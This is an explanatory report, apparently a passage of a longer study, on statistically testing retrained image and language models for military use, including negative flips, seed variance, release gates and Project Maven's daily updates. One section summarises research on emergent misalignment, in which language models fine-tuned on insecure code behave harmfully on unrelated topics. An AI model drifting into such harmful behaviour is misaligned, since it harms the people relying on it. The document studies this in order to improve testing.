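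A developer who adds 200 photographs to a training set of 100,000 and retrains the model changes both the data and the random outcome of training. A single retraining therefore can't show how much of the difference between the old and new models came from the photographs. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) lists such randomness among the reasons ordinary test methods fall short, as the Pentagon's AI manual also acknowledges.

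### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Testers can compare two versions in several ways. Overall accuracy is the share of test images that a version labels correctly. Disagreement is the share of images on which the versions give different labels, whether or not either label is right. The negative flip rate is the share of all test images that the old version labelled correctly and the new one gets wrong. Positive flips go the other way, so

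new accuracy = old accuracy + positive flips − negative flips

If two versions are equally accurate, their positive and negative flips cancel, and the accuracy figures do not reveal how many there are.

Suppose both versions label 95 per cent of 10,000 images correctly, so each makes 500 mistakes. There could be anywhere from 0 to 500 negative flips, depending on how many mistakes the versions share. If the mistakes of one version are independent of the other's, the expected number is

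10,000 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 475

Only 25 images would then defeat both versions. The accuracy is 95 per cent in every case.

Real models fall between these extremes. Jordan's test set also had 10,000 pictures, and two models disagreed on an average of 5.19 per cent of them, or 519 pictures. If the two were equally accurate, at most about 260 of those were negative flips.

Exchanging 260 old mistakes for 260 new ones can cause problems even though the total stays the same. Crews learn where a system tends to fail and compensate for it, and other software may depend on particular answers. Evidence about particular cases, such as a certain type of ambulance seen from above, also loses its value. If nobody knows in advance which trucks a model will miss, missing one truck instead of another makes no difference on average.

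### Negative flips in image classifiers

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), a paper by Amazon researchers, illustrates the problem with a photo application whose "improved" version makes mistakes on old pictures that the previous version got right. The paper compares two copies of a large image classifier, trained from different starting weights on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Each copy labelled 78.3 per cent of the test photographs correctly, but the two differed on 10.4 per cent. If the flips were equally common in both directions, replacing one copy with the other would cause negative flips on 5.2 per cent of the photographs without improving accuracy.

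The researchers then trained smaller classifiers to see what happens when the data change as well:

| What changed | Old error rate | New error rate | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the random start | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Twice as many photographs of each class | 28.58% | 23.65% | 3.98% |
| 1,000 classes instead of 500 | 19.30% | 23.65% | 8.05% |

When only the random start changed, there were about 30 per cent as many negative flips as there would have been if the two models' mistakes were independent. Two models trained on the same photographs get many of the same ones wrong.

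Doubling the number of photographs made the classifier clearly better. It corrected mistakes on about 8.9 per cent of the test images and made new ones on 4.0 per cent, so it introduced nearly one mistake for every two it removed.

Adding classes most resembles what an army does when it trains a model to recognise new vehicles. The researchers tested both versions only on photographs of the original 500 classes. The new version had to choose among twice as many labels, and it got 8.05 per cent of the photographs wrong that the old one had labelled correctly.

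### Methods that keep old answers

Yan and colleagues also tried to reduce the flips. Simply giving more weight in training to the photographs that the old version had labelled correctly achieved little. Their better method, focal distillation, also penalises the new version for departing from the old one's outputs:

penalty = error on the correct labels + weight × difference from the old outputs

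In the main experiments, the weight was six where the old version had been right and one elsewhere, so the new version was held less closely to the old one's mistakes. When only the random start changed, the method cut negative flips from 6.44 to 2.35 per cent and raised the error rate by less than 0.2 percentage points. When the number of classes doubled, it cut negative flips only from 8.05 to 7.07 per cent. The second result is probably the better guide for an army that retrains a model because new vehicles have appeared.

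An ensemble, which averages the answers of several separately trained models, did better still. Replacing one ensemble of 16 classifiers with another caused negative flips on only 1.70 per cent of photographs and also reduced the error rate. But an ensemble of this size needs about 16 times as much computation as a single classifier, which is a serious obstacle on a small drone.

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, a 2025 paper on image classifiers, links flips to small margins, where the correct label only narrowly beats the next one and a slight shift in the model can reverse the answer. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes a related problem, in which an attacker's small change to an input fools the new version but did not fool the old one. A test on unaltered photographs would miss this problem, which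 is a particular concern when an enemy paints its vehicles to deceive the model.

### Models that match until conditions change

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), a group mostly at Google, studied how identical pipelines behave outside their usual conditions. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, they call a pipeline underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on ordinary test data. The test gives no reason to prefer one of these models, though they may behave very differently in other conditions.

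They illustrate the idea with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infections grows at a rate of

transmission rate − 1 / days of infectiousness

An epidemic with a transmission rate of 0.5 a day and an infectious period of five days has a growth rate of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 a day. With a transmission rate of 0.4 and an infectious period of ten days, the growth rate is also 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The early case numbers fit both cases equally well. But if the epidemic runs its course, about 23 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and 40 per cent in the second. More of the same early data would hardly help a forecaster choose between them.

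To look for the same effect in image classifiers, the researchers trained 50 on ImageNet with different seeds and identical settings. They tested them on ordinary photographs, on photographs that they had artificially degraded as severely as the benchmark allows, and on ObjectNet, a collection of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings:

| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between models |
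|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Reduced contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

Two models with nearly identical ordinary scores could easily score 17 and 22 per cent on pixelated photographs. The ordinary scores also did little to predict which models would perform best on degraded photographs.

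The largest differences arose where every model did badly. Nobody should field a classifier that is right one time in five, so the table is limited evidence about usable systems. But the researchers also tested 30 versions of a larger and better classifier. Their accuracy averaged 86.2 per cent on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 46.2 per cent at reduced contrast, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

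A medical test in the same study is closer to a military problem. The researchers made ten versions of a model that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random starting point. The versions' results varied more on photographs from a type of camera not in the training data than on the ordinary test set. Two versions gave similarly reliable probabilities on the familiar cameras, but their reliability differed noticeably on the new one. The comparison used only 287 photographs from the new camera, too few to measure the effect precisely. An air force that buys a new sensor should still test it with the particular model it intends to use.

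### Why average accuracy hardly moves

Jordan's main experiment is the best evidence for approving a pipeline. Jordan trained the same classifier 60,000 times, with different seeds, on small colour pictures in ten classes. The fully trained models labelled 94.42 per cent of 10,000 test pictures correctly on average, and the best scored 1.4 percentage points higher than the worst.

Most of the best seeds' advantage came from luck with particular test pictures, not from better models. Jordan divided the test pictures into two halves and found that the models in the top quarter on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second.

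Each picture had its own chance of being classified correctly in a given training, and the results for different pictures were nearly independent. For example, the model got one picture right in 36.2 per cent of the trainings and another in 60.7 per cent. If those two results were independent, it would get both right 21.97 per cent of the time, and the actual figure was 21.83 per cent.

With 10,000 such coins, scores vary by chance even if the models are equally good. Jordan calculated that chance alone would give a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, and the measured value was 0.149. Because variances add, the part left for real differences between the models is about

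√(0.149² − 0.145²) ≈ 0.03 percentage points

Nearly all the models would therefore score within about a tenth of a point of the average if tested on an unlimited supply of similar pictures. The real differences were just as small across another 1,000 training runs on ImageNet.

This is compatible with the many negative flips that Yan and colleagues found. When the model is retrained, some images change from right to wrong and about as many change from wrong to right. These changes are largely unrelated, so they cancel out and the total number right stays almost the same. Tests of a few models may therefore be a good guide to the next model's average accuracy in familiar conditions, but not to which images it will get wrong.

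Stable averages also depend on how developers train the model. When Jordan used four passes through the data instead of 64, the real standard deviation rose from 0.03 to 0.52 points. A unit that shortens training to release an update sooner may therefore get less consistent models as well as less accurate ones.

Jordan also fine-tuned two sizes of the same language model 1,000 times each. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. The real standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one, so officials cannot assume that one pipeline is stable because a similar one was.

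When Jordan tested the 1,000 ImageNet models under unfamiliar conditions, using sketches, artistic renderings and ObjectNet, the real differences in average accuracy were roughly five to eight times as large as on ordinary photographs. This agrees with D'Amour and colleagues about the direction of the effect but makes it look less alarming, because even on the sketches it would take about 50 trainings to find two models more than a percentage point apart. The spread depends heavily on the particular change in conditions, so nobody can infer the effect of snow or infrared from an experiment with sketches.

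### Updates and retraining of language models

Most of the recent evidence comes from language models, so it applies only indirectly to software that recognises vehicles. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates within families of small, open models released between 2023 and 2025. They count negative flips as a share of the answers the old version got right, which gives higher figures than Yan's method of counting them as a share of all images.

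One update raised accuracy on 3,000 multiple-choice questions by 2.1 points. The new version got 365 of the 1,245 questions that the old one had answered correctly wrong, or 29.3 per cent, and correctly answered about 428 that the old one had missed. On simpler mathematics problems, the same update lost only 31 of 1,196 correct answers, or 2.6 per cent. Guessing may explain some of the difference, because a lucky guess on a hard question can easily become a wrong answer after an update. The developers had also changed more than the data and the seed, so these figures describe real product updates better than they describe simple retraining.

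Sheng and Lu then looked for warning signs that could identify likely flips while a model was in use. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, whereas comparisons between the old and new models helped more often on harder mathematics and programming. In three trials, they used a sign based on such comparisons to pick the riskiest tenth of the questions and sent those back to the old version. Overall accuracy rose by 1.8 points in one trial, stayed the same in another and fell by 0.3 points in the third. Keeping an old version as a backup therefore does not reliably undo the harm of an update.

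Other experiments isolate the effect of chance. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent weeks trying to improve the training data. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed. The models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent on their reasoning test. The gap of 7.7 points was larger than any effect they had attributed to better data or methods. They estimated that confirming their largest such effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 training runs of each kind.

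The low score came mainly from the logic questions, where results fell from more than 50 per cent to 35.6 per cent. All three models still reasoned in Greek as intended. Because the pipeline produced Greek reasoning consistently while the scores varied, an approval might reasonably cover the reasoning language but not the scores.

Random variation is sometimes small. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), one kind of fine-tuning gave accuracies between 52.0 and 52.2 per cent across three seeds, and another gave accuracies between 66.5 and 69.9 per cent across four. The variation also depends on what researchers measure. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that scores for cognitive biases varied somewhat more between seeds than scores for general knowledge. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) measured how readily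 models comply with harmful requests. In its most extreme case, five fine-tunings of one small model on the same data gave scores between 0.73 and 0.82.

Accuracy can also stay steady while the kinds of mistakes a model makes change greatly. *Persuasion Index* (2026) trained a text classifier ten times on each of several datasets. On one dataset, accuracy averaged 51 per cent with a standard deviation of only 2 points, while recall, the share of positive cases that the classifier found, averaged 59 per cent with a standard deviation of 26 points. In one training, the classifier found no positive cases. This is an extreme example, because a classifier with 51 per cent accuracy is hardly usable. But a retrained vehicle detector could also miss more trucks and raise fewer false alarms while its accuracy stayed the same.

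### Narrow training with broad effects

Experiments with language models give testers a reason to check more than the purpose for which a model was retrained. In 2025, researchers fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws, and the models began to behave harmfully on subjects unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same faulty code as material for a security course, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The code therefore cannot have been the whole cause.

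Studies disagree about how dependable the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families, model sizes and fine-tuning methods, but adds that its measured size depends on who or what judges the answers and on the threshold used. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that it was broad but uneven, with some test questions exposing it much more than others. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the harmful behaviour but describes it as more brittle than earlier work suggested. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to remove the behaviour almost at once, but this result turned out to depend largely on the length of the answers in the training data.

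Either result is a concern for testers. If the effect is robust, a narrow update can damage behaviour that nobody meant to change. If it is brittle, a minor detail such as the length of the answers may determine whether the damage occurs, and an official who approves a pipeline is unlikely to specify such details.

Developers may be able to prevent some of the damage. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces it to a pattern of activity that exists in the model before fine-tuning. In the paper's experiments, suppressing that pattern during training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. But developers can only suppress side effects that have already been found.

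A vehicle classifier cannot give harmful advice, so these experiments do not predict what it would do after retraining. They are more relevant to language models that help staff plan operations or summarise intelligence. If an army fine-tunes such a model on new maintenance manuals, testers should also retest it on its other tasks. Comparing it with a copy fine-tuned on harmless data of the same kind would help them separate the effect of the manuals from that of fine-tuning in general. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* uses such controls.

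### What approval of a pipeline would need

An official who wanted to approve a pipeline would need test results from several models, since one good result may be luck. The developers could train ten models on the same data with different seeds, and more on data from successive months. Independent testers would run all of them on ordinary photographs and on images from unfamiliar conditions, such as snow, infrared or a new camera. They would report the average, the spread and the worst result for each condition and each dangerous kind of mistake. The worst result matters because an army might field the model that produced it. If nine models mislabel 2 per cent of ambulances and the tenth mislabels 20 per cent, the average is only 3.8 per cent.

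Even the worst of ten results does not set a limit for the next model. If only the seed changes, each of the eleven models is equally likely to be the worst, so

chance that the next model is worse than all those tested = 1 / (number tested + 1)

After ten trainings, the chance that the next model will be worse than all the previous ones is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent takes 99 trainings. The next model might be only slightly worse, but in the Greek experiment one model in three was worse by more than seven points.

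New data weaken the inference further. The formula assumes that the next training run resembles the earlier ones, but armies often retrain because something has changed. Training runs on data from successive months would show how the pipeline usually responds to new data, but not how it will respond to a vehicle or disguise that nobody has yet photographed.

For tests on stored photographs, approving a pipeline would save little work. Training ten models takes far more computation than running one finished model on an independent test set, so testers may as well test the version that the army intends to field. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021), an MIT Lincoln Laboratory report for the Pentagon, recommends a new evaluation when developers update a model, using data that the developers have not seen. It also recommends testing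 with degraded photographs and under conditions that differ from the training data.

Repeated training could be more useful for deciding when to repeat an operational test, which costs far more. Testers could take the best and the worst of the ten models to the range. If crews do their job equally well with both, the testers have some reason to expect the same with a later model whose results fall between those two. If crews do much worse with one, small differences between versions matter, and the testers will need to repeat the operational test more often.

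## How many tests each new version needs

Testers who run every new version on their own photographs can also automate the decision whether to accept it. A statistical gate tests each version on labelled examples and accepts it if the results meet conditions that officials set in advance. Otherwise, the old version stays in service. Most of the effort goes into collecting and labelling the examples, and testers can calculate how many they need.

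### The ease.ml/ci gate

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, describe what they believe was the first such gate for machine learning. One team holds the test examples and writes the conditions, and another submits models. The conditions can combine the accuracy of the new model, the accuracy of the old one and the share of answers on which the two differ. A team might require a new version to be two percentage points more accurate and to change no more than 10 per cent of the old answers. In the mode meant for rapid development, developers learn only whether a version has passed. The software also counts how often the test set has been used and signals that a new one is needed when further results would be unreliable.

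A sample gives only an estimate of accuracy, so the team chooses a tolerance and an acceptable chance of error. The basic formula is

examples = ln(1 / chance of error) / (2 × tolerance²)

For a tolerance of one percentage point and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, this gives 9.21 / 0.0002, or about 46,000 examples for a single model. Renggli and colleagues regard 30,000 to 60,000 labels for every 32 versions as practical, because two to four engineers can produce that many in a day at two seconds per label. Military photographs probably take longer to label, because someone has to find out what each camouflaged object was.

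The largest saving comes from labelling only the examples on which the two versions disagree, which is the idea behind differential testing. If the versions differ on at most 10 per cent of examples, 2,188 labels, or about three hours' work, are enough to compare them to within one percentage point. But this comparison doesn't measure how often either version fails.

The researchers tried the gate on eight successive models from a competition to recognise emotions in messages. The competition's 5,509 test messages were enough for the gate, whereas the basic formula would have required 44,268. Under each of three conditions, the gate kept the seventh model instead of the eighth, consistent with the models' accuracy on the test data.

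### A limit on the failure rate

Average accuracy is a poor guard against rare and dangerous errors. Suppose an army will accept a version only if it labels fewer than one ambulance in 1,000 as a military truck. Testers show it n pictures of ambulances and pass it if it never makes that mistake. A version with a failure rate of p has a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of passing. To keep that chance to 5 per cent for a version exactly at the limit, the testers need

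0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

or 2,995 pictures without a failure. With a release every two weeks and new pictures each time, that comes to 26 × 2,995 = 77,870 a year.

The 95 per cent confidence means that the test stops at least 19 out of 20 versions with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher. It is not the probability that a version that passes is good, which also depends on how often the developers produce such bad versions. Nearly every version that passes will be good if they seldom do, but every one will be bad if they produce nothing else.

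The calculation assumes that testers know the correct labels and draw the pictures at random from the conditions in which crews will use the model. It also assumes that each picture is an independent trial, which is easy to violate. If the 2,995 pictures are frames from 30 videos, and the model gets each video either entirely right or entirely wrong, the testers have only 30 trials. Thirty trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 10 per cent. Methods with stronger mathematical guarantees depend on assumptions too. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026), detectors designed to limit false alarms raised an alarm in all 135 runs on real forecast data.

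The zero-failure rule also rejects many good versions. A version that fails on one picture in 10,000, a tenth of the allowed rate, has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 2,995 pictures. If the testers allow one failure, they need about 4,740 pictures, and the chance of rejecting this version drops to 8 per cent.

### Twenty-six verdicts a year

If all 26 versions in a year were exactly at the limit, the separate tests would let at least one through with a probability of 1 − 0.95²⁶, or 74 per cent. An army that wants 95 per cent confidence in the whole year's verdicts can divide the 5 per cent chance of error among them:

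n ≥ ln(0.05 / 26) / ln 0.999 ≈ 6,250.7

Each version then needs 6,251 new pictures, and the year's total is 162,526.

The testers could also use one hidden set all year. Dividing the chance of error among the versions works even if the verdicts are not independent, so the same 6,251 pictures would serve all 26 versions if the developers learned nothing about the results. But the developers will notice which versions go into service. They will learn a little about the hidden pictures from each verdict and may adapt the next version to those pictures, perhaps without meaning to.

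Renggli and colleagues allow for this by counting what the developers could have built. The second version may depend on whether the first passed, so there are two possible second versions, four possible third versions, and so on. Over 26 releases, this makes 2²⁶ − 1 possible versions, about 67 million. The developers will build only 26 of them, but a test strict enough for all 67 million is safe whichever 26 they build:

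n ≥ ln(0.05 / 67,108,863) / ln 0.999 ≈ 21,007.1

| How the army tests 26 versions | Pictures per test | New pictures a year | What the 95% covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pictures every time | 2,995 | 77,870 | Each verdict separately |
| New pictures every time | 6,251 | 162,526 | All verdicts together |
| One hidden set, developers learn nothing | 6,251 | 6,251 | All verdicts together |
| One hidden set, developers learn pass or fail | 21,008 | 21,008 | All verdicts together |

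The number of pictures needed grows with the logarithm of the number of possible versions, so another release adds only about 700 to the hidden set. But under the zero-failure rule, the good version, which fails once in 10,000 pictures, would have only a 12 per cent chance of passing a test of 21,008. To pass it 95 per cent of the time, the testers would need to use about 40,000 pictures and allow seven failures, so 21,000 is a minimum.

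In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues found less wasteful ways to divide the allowed chance of error. Several of them work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical software. In their method, when a version is approved, its share of the allowance goes to later versions. If the developers expect every version to pass, they can assign the whole 5 per cent to that sequence. They can then reuse the same 2,995 pictures for each new version until the first rejection, which uses up the allowance. In the paper's experiments, such methods approved a substantially larger number of beneficial changes than the simpler division while still controlling the error rate.

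### Leaked results and a changing enemy

The figure of 21,000 holds only if the developers learn nothing beyond pass or fail. If the testers report one of ten grades instead, the number of possible versions grows tenfold with each release, and the set needs about 61,000 pictures. If the testers show the developers which pictures the model got wrong, the developers can train on those pictures, and the guarantee fails no matter how large the hidden set is.

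Keeping the independent test set secret, as the Pentagon's AI manual requires, is therefore not enough. Testers must also limit what they report about it, but developers need details to repair faults. One solution is to keep two test sets, one for diagnosing faults and one used only to decide whether a version passes.

Reusing a test set often does less harm than the theory allows for. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) acknowledges this, although its gate for self-improving AI systems still guards against every possible history of decisions. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) mentions one explanation, that developers try fewer different ideas than the number of submissions suggests. But *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) demonstrates a deliberate attack that exploits even restricted reports when they cover several criteria. The paper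 does not establish how often this problem arises in ordinary development. A contractor paid for each version that passes has a stronger motive than most developers to exploit the reports.

Changes in the enemy undermine the calculation more. Suppose the enemy's medical units adopt a new type of ambulance, which soon makes up a tenth of those on the road, and the model mislabels half of the new ones. Its failure rate is now 5 per cent, 50 times the limit, yet it may still pass every test on the old pictures. If the testers replace the test set every eight weeks, each set serves four releases and needs about 7,600 pictures, so they need almost 50,000 pictures a year. They also need pictures of the new ambulance, which nobody has in the first days. Renggli and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot detect such drift.

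The conditions can also be too weak. If each version may be half a point less accurate than its predecessor, accuracy could fall by 13 points over 26 releases without any version being rejected. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) studies this gradual decline, known as bio-creep. One of its policies compares each new version with the version that officials first approved.

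*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) describes a gate that tests each category, such as ambulances, separately to catch a decline in any one of them. The gate keeps the old version unless the evidence shows that no category has become worse by more than a set tolerance. In the paper's simulations, a gate that blocked new versions only on clear evidence of harm accepted harmful versions more often as the number of categories grew. Developers should therefore have to show that a new version is safe, but this requires enough pictures of every category.

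### How far old evidence counts

So far, each version has received no credit for its predecessor's record. The international safety standard IEC 61508 is just as strict. According to Salako, Strigini and Zhao's *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (2021), it accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. They find this too severe because small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability, though they can.

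Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated how much credit an assessor can safely give. In one of their examples, the assessor is 99 per cent confident that the old system fails no more than once in 1,000 uses, and 90 per cent confident that the new one is no worse. Both beliefs hold together with a probability of at least 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89. The assessor claims nothing else, so the method assumes the worst about the remaining 11 per cent. Before any test of the new system, the expected failure rate could be as high as

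1 − 0.89 × (1 − 0.001) ≈ 11.1 per cent

Trials without a failure then make very bad systems implausible. The table gives the highest expected failure rate compatible with the assessor's beliefs. The paper reports the results for 90 per cent confidence, and its formula gives those for 50 per cent:

| Trials of the new system, all without failure | 90% confident that it is no worse | 50% confident |
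|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% | 51.0% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.13% |
| 10,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

After ten trials without a failure, an assessor who began by considering every failure rate equally likely would still expect a failure rate of 1/12, or 8.3 per cent. Expected rates like this are averages over the assessor's uncertainty, which is a weaker claim than 95 per cent confidence in a limit. The same worst-case reasoning can also give such a limit. To be 95 per cent confident that the new system fails no more than twice in 1,000 uses, the assessor with 90 per cent confidence needs 853 trials without a failure, compared with 1,497 for the ordinary test. The assessor with 50 per cent confidence needs 2,980, more than the ordinary test needs without evidence from the old system, because the method treats all the remaining doubt as pessimistically as possible. Littlewood and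 colleagues report a similar case, in which an assessor with 90 per cent confidence needs 100,000 trials and an ordinary test needs 40,394.

The result therefore depends on how confident somebody is that the new version is no worse than the old one, and they have to justify that confidence before testing. If only the random seed has changed, neither version has an advantage, and the confidence should be about 50 per cent. It should be slightly lower if the army kept the old version because that version had done unusually well in tests. More training data justify higher confidence, but the negative flips in earlier experiments are a reason for caution about any particular kind of mistake. The assessor also can't base this confidence on a comparison using the test pictures and then count the same pictures as trials.

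More trials cannot reduce the worst case in the table to less than 0.1 per cent, the limit the assessor believed the old system met. One way to get a lower figure is to give some probability to the old system having no faults. If that probability is 50 per cent, 10,000 trials reduce the worst case to 0.0037 per cent. Engineers might defend such a belief about a simple program that shuts down a reactor, but nobody could reasonably hold it about an image classifier. Another way is to specify a full probability distribution for the old system's failure rate, which requires knowing much more about that system.

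Even an assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one cannot simply start from the old system's estimates. Littlewood and colleagues prove that those estimates become too optimistic once the new system begins to pass tests. If the old system was very bad, the new one may be only moderately bad, and a moderately bad system takes longer to expose by testing.

A later paper, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), calculates how much new testing old evidence can replace. Its example is a self-driving car that has driven in winter and will now drive in summer. The assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 80 per cent confident, for each season, that the car fails no more than once in 10,000 situations. Under these assumptions, 1,000 winter situations without a failure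 replace about 120 in summer. The paper lists retraining among the changes that make old evidence uncertain, but its calculation assumes the car's software stays the same and leaves software changes to future work.

In some of Salako and colleagues' examples, as the old version's safe record grows, the number of trials the new version needs first falls and then rises. It rises because the assessor considers it possible that the old version is nearly perfect and the new one is not, and a very long safe record makes this more plausible.

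### Failures too rare to test for

Some requirements are far stricter than one failure in 1,000. Civil airliners must have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why testing alone cannot establish such a rate. For an observer with no prior opinion, a program that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours would therefore require a billion hours of testing without a failure.

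Testing many copies at once can still take too long. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a paper from a NASA research centre, Butler and Finelli (1991) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

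The same calculation applies to self-driving cars, at a less extreme rate. *Certified Control* (2021) cites an estimate that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it is safer than human drivers. The formula used for the ambulances gives the same number when applied to the American rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At the time, Waymo, one of the leading developers, had driven about 20 million miles.

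Correcting one fault after another is a slow way to reach very low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from a command and control system that its developers repaired after each failure. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total time on test grew almost twelvefold, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. The common faults appear early, and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini add that a bad correction can do unlimited harm, and that a long run without failure seems to be the only way to rule this out. An army that retrains a model every two weeks replaces each version before it can complete such a run.

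### What a range can supply

Tests on a range involve far fewer trials. If all 15 missiles in the test office's sample plan hit their targets, the result would rule out only failure rates above 18 per cent. The F-35's initial operational test included about 88 open-air trials besides the 64 in the simulator. Eighty-eight trials without a failure would rule out failure rates above 3.3 per cent. To run 2,995 live trials in the ten working days between two releases, a range would have to complete 300 a day.

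| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure (95% confidence) | Where an army might get them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | A range |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | A long series on a range, or a validated simulator |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | Stored pictures, or a validated simulator |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | A very large collection of pictures |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | Long service with a version that nobody changes |

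Ukraine flies enough small drones each month to reach some of the larger numbers, but combat flights are not controlled trials.

Simulated trials are much cheaper. In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026), AI systems kept proposing new versions of a statistical decision rule. A gate tested 198 updates, each on large numbers of simulated datasets, and deployed 117. The limit on the false-positive rate was 5 per cent, and the deployed versions never exceeded 5.8 per cent in 690 scenarios that the gate had not tested. However, statistical datasets are easy to simulate faithfully, while the F-35's simulator took years to validate.

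A fast gate can therefore check overall accuracy, the share of answers that have changed, and moderately rare mistakes on familiar pictures, if testers have enough examples for each dangerous kind of mistake. It can also reject a bad version before it uses range time. It cannot show within two weeks that a crew will use the new version well, that the model will recognise a disguise nobody has photographed, or that a fatal error occurs less than once in a million uses.

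For the rarest failures, Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on the software failing so rarely. For example, British guidelines for nuclear plants did not let engineers assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, which encouraged them to add separate safety mechanisms.

A weapon could have a runtime limit, a separate and fixed mechanism that overrides the model when its output leaves a permitted range. For example, a drone might carry a map of places where it must never fire. If the model selects a wrong target once in every 1,000 choices and the map blocks 99 out of 100 of those shots, the drone will fire at a wrong target once in every 100,000 choices. Retraining doesn't alter the map, but it may change where the model's errors fall. If most of them fall outside the marked places, the map will block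 far fewer than 99 in 100, so testers have to check the new model and the map together.

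## Retraining target-recognition models in Project Maven and Project AMMO

Project Maven began retraining recognition models for American forces in war zones in 2017, before the Pentagon had any general guidance on testing them. The Navy's Project AMMO later did the same for underwater vehicles that hunt for mines. Both programmes learned to deliver new versions to users within days. Their officials and suppliers have been more willing to publish how fast they update a model than how well the new version works.

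### Six retrainings in five days

Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, set up Maven in April 2017 to search video from drones. Allen (2017) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that a team of analysts working around the clock could study only a fraction of what one drone recorded. Experts had advised the Pentagon to begin with a narrow task in which occasional failures would not be disastrous, and counting cars and people seemed to qualify. People labelled more than 150,000 images by hand, while analysts tried unfinished models and told the developers what was wrong. In early December, the first models reached analysts working against Islamic State.

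Accounts of the next few days differ slightly. Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, a deputy chief of Maven, said that the first model went to Africa Command, where staff retrained it six times in five days, according to C4ISRNET's *What the Pentagon is learning from its massive machine learning project* (2018). Maven's director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, said it was refined six times in about eight days, according to UAS Vision. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* places the first deployment in the Middle East. By either officer's count, each version lasted about a day on average. The team released more models in March and April 2018, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon’s Project Maven AI Program Already Deploying Capabilities, Looking to Expand*.

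Floyd described how an update worked. If the software marks a palm tree as a person, the analyst presses a button labelled "Train AI", which saves the video frames just before and after the mistake. The team sends these frames out of the war zone to people who correct the labels, some of them airmen waiting for their security clearances. The developer retrains and optimises the model, and the team sends the new version back to the field. Maven's staff had expected this to take a long time, but Floyd said they could do it in about a day or less.

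He describes retraining and then release without mentioning a test. He may have left it out, since other sources describe Maven's tests in some detail. But a one-day update leaves time for little more than an automated check on stored images.

Analysts can also use the button to report false alarms more easily than missed objects. An analyst can report an overlooked person only after spotting that person unaided, and Floyd said the models sometimes found things the human eye had missed. A model retrained mainly on reports of false alarms might learn to mark fewer things, which would look like an improvement to the analysts even as the model overlooked more people.

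### Tests on withheld pictures

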